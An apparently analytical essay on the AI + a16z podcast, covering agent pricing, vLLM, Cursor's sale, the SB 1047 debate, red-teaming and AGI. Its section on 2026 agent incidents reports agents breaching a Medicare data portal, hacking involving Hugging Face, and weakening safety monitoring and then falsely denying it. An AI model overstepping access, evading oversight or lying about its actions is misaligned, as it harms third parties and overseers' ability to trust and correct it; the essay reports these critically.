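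The optimists' predictions about coding have also held up well. Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks with the model and placed it among those that are "fully capable AI Engineers".

Outside coding, the evidence is more mixed. Even the new model scored below 75 percent on OSWorld 2.0, and in April 2026 Levie and the partners were still discussing why other office agents struggled.

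Appenzeller favoured defining an agent as a system that decides for itself when it has finished. A coding agent can run tests to check its work first, but an agent that writes a sales plan has only the model's own judgement, and extra time won't help much if the model cannot detect that the plan is poor. For now, this limitation fits his picture of a person made more productive better than the digital worker that 11x was selling.

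### Paying for work instead of seats

Business software companies usually charge per seat, or a fee for each user, so they can lose revenue when an agent does some of the users' work. Suppose a company has 100 support staff and pays $100 a month for each seat. If an agent takes over half the conversations and the company cuts its staff to 50, the software supplier's monthly seat fees fall from $10,000 to $5,000, even if the supplier also made the agent.

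Jesse Zhang, whose company Decagon sells customer support agents, told the a16z partner Kimberly Tan in December 2024 that a supplier can charge for each conversation the agent handles or for each problem it resolves. According to the notes on My Podcast Data, he said most customers chose to pay per conversation because it was simpler and more predictable. He thought this pricing favoured start-ups, because an established supplier that launches an agent reduces demand for the per-seat licences it already sells.

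The customers' choice is a little surprising, because paying per resolution, unlike paying per conversation, puts the risk of failure on the supplier. But it also requires the two sides to agree on what counts as resolved, since a customer who gives up in frustration also stops writing. In July 2025, Scott Woody argued more broadly to Casado that the value of software was shifting from how many people have access to it to the work it performs. Woody is the chief executive of Metronome, a billing company that benefits when pricing becomes more complicated.

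Appenzeller and colleagues discussed a pitch that some start-ups were using to price their agents: if a human worker costs $50,000 a year, an agent that does the same job is a bargain at $30,000. Appenzeller expected this pricing to last only until competitors arrived. He used to pay a translator by the page, and now pays a tiny fraction of a cent for the same page from ChatGPT. Bornstein said sophisticated buyers were already offering suppliers the cost of their GPUs plus a premium.

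Li, who plays Pokémon Go, offered it as a counterexample. The game charges players thousands of times the cost of storage to keep a few more Pokémon, and they pay because they cannot keep them anywhere else. Suppliers of agents can likewise keep their prices from falling if customers have no good substitute, but most have many competitors, so Appenzeller's argument applies to more of the market than Li's.

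### Making inference cheaper

If prices fall towards costs, the cost of inference matters a great deal. In a16z's *Inferact* (2026), Bornstein interviewed Simon Mo and Woosuk Kwon, who lead vLLM, an open source program for running models. They had founded the company Inferact to develop it further. Kwon began the work in 2022 as a side project at Berkeley to speed up a slow demo, and thought it might take a couple of weeks.

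Older image models were easy to run efficiently because a server could crop every picture to the same size and process a batch at once. With an LLM, one user sends a word and another sends hundreds of pages, and nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. If the server waits for the longest answer in a batch, much of the GPU sits idle. vLLM instead produces one token at each step for every request in progress, so a new request can take the place of one that has finished.

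Memory is the other constraint. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed, known as the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Kwon's method, PagedAttention, divides this cache into small blocks that can sit anywhere in memory, much as an operating system divides a computer's memory. The server no longer has to reserve room for the longest possible answer, so it can handle more requests on the same chip at a lower cost each.

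Agents make this harder. The server can delete the cache when a person has finished chatting, but it cannot distinguish an agent waiting one second for a script from one waiting hours for someone's approval. Keeping the cache ties up memory that other requests need, while deleting it may force the server to repeat the computation.

Mo also said vLLM reduces engineering work. If 20 models each had to work on five kinds of chip, developers would need 100 separate adaptations. With vLLM in the middle, each model and each chip needs only one, or 25 in all. Nvidia, AMD, Google and several model developers contribute to the project for this reason. Mo estimated from its usage data that 400,000 to 500,000 GPUs were running vLLM around the clock. Amazon had used it for its shopping assistant, Rufus.

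A task can cost more even when tokens get cheaper. If an agent makes 50 calls to a model where a chatbot made one, and the price of a call falls by 90 percent, the task still costs five times as much. A supplier that charges per conversation has to absorb the extra cost.

The speakers discussed money more openly than in most episodes. Bornstein told listeners that a16z had given vLLM its first open source grant and had later invested in a related company. Mo said open source was sometimes Inferact's only priority, and Bornstein joked that founders were not supposed to tell their investors that. A free program that lowers everyone's costs does not by itself earn Inferact anything, but it does help the many companies in a16z's portfolio that pay for inference.

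### The sale of Cursor

Cursor's staff appeared on the show three times in about four months. Ryo Lu, its head of design, was a guest in November 2025. Michael Truell, its chief executive, spoke to Casado around the turn of the year. In March 2026 the feed carried an episode of Cursor's podcast in which Truell interviewed Patrick Collison of Stripe, an investor in Cursor. The notes for Truell's conversation with Casado, as reproduced by the podcast directory Liveradious, call Cursor "the fastest-growing developer tool ever built".

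a16z had money in it too. Dotan (2026), in *A16z’s Martin Casado*, an article for the venture capital newsletter Newcomer, describes the sale of Cursor as the biggest exit by acquisition of all time. Four days separated it from the sale of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models and which returned more than 50 times the investment in two years. How much a16z made on Cursor is unclear. The buyer, SpaceX, has since renamed the product Grok Build, as DevOps.com reported in December 2026.

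The podcast can hardly have affected the price much, so the sale is better evidence about the product. According to the show's notes, Truell and his cofounders chose to build a code editor while everyone else was building agents. In April 2025 Appenzeller still used Cursor as his example of a tool that keeps the user in a tight loop with the model rather than working alone for as long as possible. Investors in agents therefore had one of their greatest successes with a company whose product was at first closer to a copilot than an agent.

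## What the podcast has said about AGI, risk and regulation

Most of Harris's interviews were about products and markets, but in June 2024 he and Midha discussed an AI safety bill in *California’s Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024). The California Senate had passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The firm ran the conversation on its main podcast and used the episode notes to urge listeners to read the bill and spread the word. About two weeks later, Midha published an edited text, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024).

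AI + a16z had already carried a similar argument on 24 May, when, according to My Podcast Data, it reran an interview with Arthur Mensch, head of the French model developer Mistral. Mensch told Midha that an LLM is a neutral tool, much like a programming language. He thought governments should regulate the applications people build with it.

### Midha's case and the terms of the bill

SB 1047 would have applied to models above a compute threshold of 10^26 total training operations. After an amendment, the training also had to cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks, take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and be able to shut the models down.

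Midha compared training operations to the steel in a car, which helps to distinguish a truck from a sedan but not to determine what either can do. He said that as algorithms improved, models trained with far less computing would match the largest ones of 2024, so the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models" and hurt start-ups.

Midha's premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If a developer can match a 10^26 model with 10^25 operations, the new model falls below the threshold, so a fixed threshold covers too few models as algorithms improve. Cheaper chips do bring more developers above 10^26, but the bill's cost condition offsets this. If the price of computing falls by 90%, a training run that used to cost $100 million costs $10 million, and the bill no longer applies to it. An earlier draft also covered any model that performed as well as a 10^26 model of 2024,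 and Midha's objection was fair when applied to that clause.

He also objected that nobody had settled whether the $100 million threshold included salaries, data or failed training runs, and he expected big companies' lawyers to shape the answer. He wanted liability only for people who misuse models, and none for developers. He said that holding a developer responsible for someone else's modified version was like blaming a carmaker for a crash in a car that the driver had altered. He predicted that open source research would be "completely crushed" and that start-ups would leave California. He called the fears of catastrophe largely science fiction, thought models were highly unlikely to go rogue, and said they were "no different than databases". He wanted lawmakers to worry about phishing and deepfakes instead, and to fund AI for defence.

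In *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), an August episode of the Lawfare podcast, the bill's author answered most of these points. Wiener said developers had to give "reasonable assurance", which meant testing for a real risk of catastrophe and reducing it. They did not have to eliminate the risk or prove their models harmless. The harms in question were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or damage to infrastructure costing more than $500 million, and others on that scale. A company could not avoid the bill by moving to Austin, because it covered anyone doing business in California. As for the charge that big companies were writing the rules for their own benefit, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

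Wiener had also amended the bill to meet complaints about open models. A developer no longer had to be able to shut down copies that had left its possession, and was not responsible for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned. These changes addressed much of the objection Midha made with his car analogy. Wiener accused some people at a16z of spreading the false claim that the bill would send developers to prison. The firm's text mentioned jail for perjury if a developer misrepresented a model's capabilities to the regulator, but Midha went on to speak as though anyone who did advanced research risked jail.

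Wiener gave his weakest answer when his interviewer, the law professor Kevin Frazier, asked how the developer of an open model could give reasonable assurance that a bad actor abroad would not make a small change to it and use it to cause a catastrophe. Wiener said he was not a technologist and referred the question to people who do the testing. A company that hosts its own model can cut off a dangerous user, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. On this point, Midha had identified a real drawback of the bill.

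Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Fortune (2024) described Casado as a particularly forceful opponent of it and quoted his admission: "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias".

States have since passed milder laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares the start-ups Midha was worried about. Because these laws rely mostly on disclosure, we cannot tell from them whether SB 1047 would have driven anyone out of California.

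### The Macintosh G4

The edited text labels the questions "a16z", but Harris was the only interviewer. In it, he says that Apple's Macintosh G4, a desktop computer from 1999, was powerful enough to have been "regulated as a national security threat" under the bill's parameters. Midha replies that this is "a great historical example".

The G4 comparison is wrong because it confuses a computer's speed with the total number of operations in a training run. A G4 could do roughly 10^9 operations a second, so it would have needed 10^17 seconds, or around three billion years, to reach 10^26. Even if the threshold had been a speed, the G4 would have fallen short by a factor of 10^17. The mistake probably began with an earlier question, which gave the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". Midha explained correctly that the figure counts the operations in training, but he didn't correct the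 question.

The comparison has a basis in history. In 1999, US export rules treated computers above a certain speed as supercomputers and restricted their sale to some countries. The G4 was fast enough to qualify, Apple boasted about it in its advertising, and the government soon raised the limit. This supports Midha's general point that a fixed number in a technology law can go out of date within a few years. But ordinary computers were bound to pass a limit on speed as they improved, whereas SB 1047's limit applied to the size of a single project. The bill also had a cost condition and, in the version Wiener was defending, let officials adjust the number of operations after a few years.

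### Red teams and the price of AGI

In August 2024, AI + a16z itself took up safety in *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams* (Webster and Midha, 2024), which discussed red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws before someone else does. Webster's company, Promptfoo, makes an open source tool for this. He wanted to move the discussion from existential threats to harms that were already happening. He said that perhaps five big labs could afford specialised red teams and that everyone else was "left in the dark".

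This is a good argument for making safety tools widely available, but it has no bearing on whether the existential threats are real. Webster had learned about present harms first-hand. He founded Promptfoo after Discord's users systematically broke the AI agent he built there, according to a16z's *Why Social Engineering Now Works on Machines*, the notes to one of his later appearances. The company's agents hold 30,000 conversations with a customer's system, trying to get it to bypass its safeguards. Promptfoo was meant to serve everyone outside the big labs, but OpenAI has since bought it, according to SANS's *SEC595*.

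Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, though speakers on the show define it differently. In *The Best Way to Achieve AGI Is to Invent It*, Domingos and Casado (November 2024) discussed whether the industry was on the way to AGI. Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, was unsure whether scaling laws, by which models improve regularly as developers add data and computing, would lead to human-level intelligence. He also predicted that AGI would not need a trillion dollars, which would make spending that much on it "a very bad investment".

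The industry is now spending on that scale, and a 2026 a16z episode is titled *The $1 Trillion AI Buildout*. But much of the money pays for running models for customers, so the spending doesn't show that AGI needs a trillion dollars. Domingos could still be right that better ideas would have been cheaper.

### Regulating use instead of development

Perault (2025) set out a16z's general position on regulation in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, arguing that no single law controls how people build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (January 2026), Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, put the policymakers' side to Casado and Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal and policy officer. All three worked for the firm whose position they were discussing.

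Casado's argument depends on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with computers. A model that supplies a step amateurs could never work out themselves adds much more risk than one that only repeats instructions anyone can find in a library. Casado said lawmakers cannot write a sensible rule until they know which new risks it should address. He added that Dawn Song, a Berkeley security researcher who is more worried about AI than he is, still considers this an open research question. Until it is answered, he would enforce existing laws on computer use.

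Ramaswamy, a former prosecutor, offered malware as a precedent. Writing malware is not a crime in the United States, since security testers write it too, but using it to break into someone else's computer is. He added that laws against discrimination in hiring and lending already apply to companies that use AI. He said any new laws that proved necessary should not mention a particular technology, because a definition based on LLMs would soon be out of date.

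Perault pointed out that governments also regulate cars and airlines. Casado replied that special rules apply to a computer once somebody installs it in an aeroplane. That only partly answers Perault's point, because aviation authorities also regulate development by approving an aircraft's design before passengers board it.

Casado allowed an exception. He said there might be a case for restricting how people develop a system if nobody could contain it and someone could demonstrate that it posed a risk today's computers do not, but "we have not shown that at all".

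He was more specific about the harm done by regulation. He said a venture investor had just withdrawn an offer to a start-up because of uncertainty over the rules, and he thought losing the offer would probably kill the company. He also said that about 80 percent of the start-ups that pitched to him using open models used Chinese ones. He blamed this partly on American developers' fear of regulation and copyright suits, though he conceded that a country in second place also has commercial reasons to give its models away. One withdrawn offer and an investor's impression of his own meetings are thin evidence for a national policy, but his account of Chinese models fits other reports that American companies have been adopting them.

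### Missing pieces and self-improvement

On 10 March 2026 the feed carried an interview from *The Jack Neel Podcast* with Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit. According to the notes in a16z's feed, Masad argues that AI represents "empowerment rather than existential risk". But a technology can be both, since a tool that lets untrained people write software can also help them write an attack.

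A week later Vishal Misra, who studies how LLMs work, told Casado that his experiments showed that a transformer revises its predictions in a precise, mathematically predictable way as it reads new information. He did not take this as a sign of consciousness, and he thought AGI would require two abilities that LLMs lack. The first is continual learning. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so a user's correction on Monday is lost by Tuesday unless some program puts it back into the prompt. The second is understanding cause and effect instead of matching patterns. A pattern-matcher may learn that umbrellas and wet streets go together without knowing that closing the umbrellas will not dry the street.

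In April, the a16z partner Malika Aubakirova devoted an episode to continual learning. According to a16z, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, had said on the firm's main show by August that society may already have entered an AGI era. He and Misra don't necessarily disagree about the technology, because a system that cannot learn from experience may still do enough work to change an economy.

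In June Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, formerly of Google and Anthropic, described their plans for AI that does AI research. They founded Mirendil to develop it, and a16z led the company's seed round. According to a summary of a16z's *The Case for AI That Improves Itself* (2026), from the firm's Deep Dives series, they say such systems could cut a specialised research team from hundreds of people to as few as two. They see self-improvement as gradual, with people and many AI agents working together to build the next generation of agents. They argue that companies that earn their money by charging for access to a model have little reason to share technology that would let customers train their own.

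They also hope that twice as many agents will solve a problem twice as fast. This works only for tasks that agents can do at the same time. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, for instance while everyone waits for a training run, adding agents can never make it more than ten times faster. This limit is consistent with their view that progress will be gradual, but a tenfold increase in the speed of AI research would still leave outsiders much less time to notice a dangerous result. The founders favoured making implementation safer over restricting access.

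### A StarCraft champion

In August 2026 Casado, Sinofsky and Torenberg discussed what AI's success in mathematics meant. A Chinese translation of the transcript, in 凤凰网's *知名风投a16z：过去75年的“创新方法论”，AI已经彻底改写* (2026), credits the discussion to "the a16z podcast", which suggests it ran on the firm's main show. The available listings of AI + a16z stop before August, so it is unclear whether that feed carried it too.

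Casado compared the AI to the best StarCraft player in history, very impressive at a game but hard to connect to economic value. He reasoned that the combined salaries of all the postdocs who had worked on these problems would be small, so the market had never made the solutions a priority. Sinofsky saw more in the results and recalled the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map. Mathematicians reduced it to a finite number of cases and had a computer check them all. He said that once people can treat a whole class of problems as solvable, they can build on that without starting again each time.

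The conversation opened with a tweet about someone who had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI helped to prove it that November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. These results leave little doubt that AI is good at mathematics, but they don't refute Casado, who was asking whether the solutions are worth money.

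His argument from salaries is also weak because researchers' pay reflects what somebody was willing to spend on a problem, not what its solution is worth. A theorem is free to use once it is published, and it may be decades before anyone profits from it, often in a different business, so few companies will pay for one. Number theory, for example, had little commercial use until it became the basis of much of the encryption that protects online shopping.

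Casado still thought he had been right to doubt a rapid takeoff through self-improvement, but he also admitted a mistake. He had not expected that developers could keep investing so heavily and that the scaling laws would keep holding. He no longer tried to predict what a model that cost $20 billion to create could do. In January he had maintained that these were "just computer systems" and that existing regulation was adequate until someone demonstrated otherwise. His uncertainty in August makes that position riskier, because the first proof that regulation is inadequate may be an accident.

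### The agent incidents of 2026

By then some of the evidence Casado had asked for was arriving. On 26 August the evaluation group METR published an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* calls it a hacking incident. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News.

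These incidents count against Midha's claim that models are no different from databases, since a database does not break into other computers while carrying out an unrelated task. They also show a gap in the malware precedent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law that Ramaswamy cited, mainly covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission. If a developer runs an agent for a legitimate purpose and the agent breaks into a computer, there may be no malicious user to prosecute. A rule on use could still cover this by making whoever runs an agent responsible for what it does, but in this case that would make the developer liable, which Midha wanted to avoid.

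It is less clear whether the incidents meet Casado's condition. The agents got past limits people had set for them, but the incidents don't show a system that nobody can contain, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. The incidents also don't show that AI will build weapons or take over, so they can't settle Midha's dispute with people who fear that. According to the firm's listing, Sinofsky argued on MTS, another a16z programme, that the language people use to describe AI failures makes them harder to understand. That caution is reasonable for words such as "lied", but a breach of a government portal is serious whatever one believes about the agent's motives.

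### Guests who fear catastrophe

Between April 2024 and June 2026, no episode description in the listings from My Podcast Data, Metacast and Liveradious describes a guest arguing that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some guests came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders have warned of such risks, but the descriptions of their episodes focus on their products. Sam Altman's episode, for example, covers Sora, energy and OpenAI's strategy.

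Episode descriptions are short and some break off in mid-sentence, so a guest may well have raised the danger even if it isn't in the notes. The search also doesn't cover episodes after June 2026. The closest to a dissenting guest was Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who discussed the Hugging Face investigation on MTS. When Patel interviewed Greenblatt for his own podcast, one chapter was titled "From reward hacking to takeover". No available listing shows whether the MTS conversation also ran on AI + a16z.

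In January Casado complained that when a16z joined the debate on AI policy, one side, the academics and investors who favoured innovation, "just was not represented at all". Judging by its episode notes, AI + a16z did not represent the people who fear a catastrophe.
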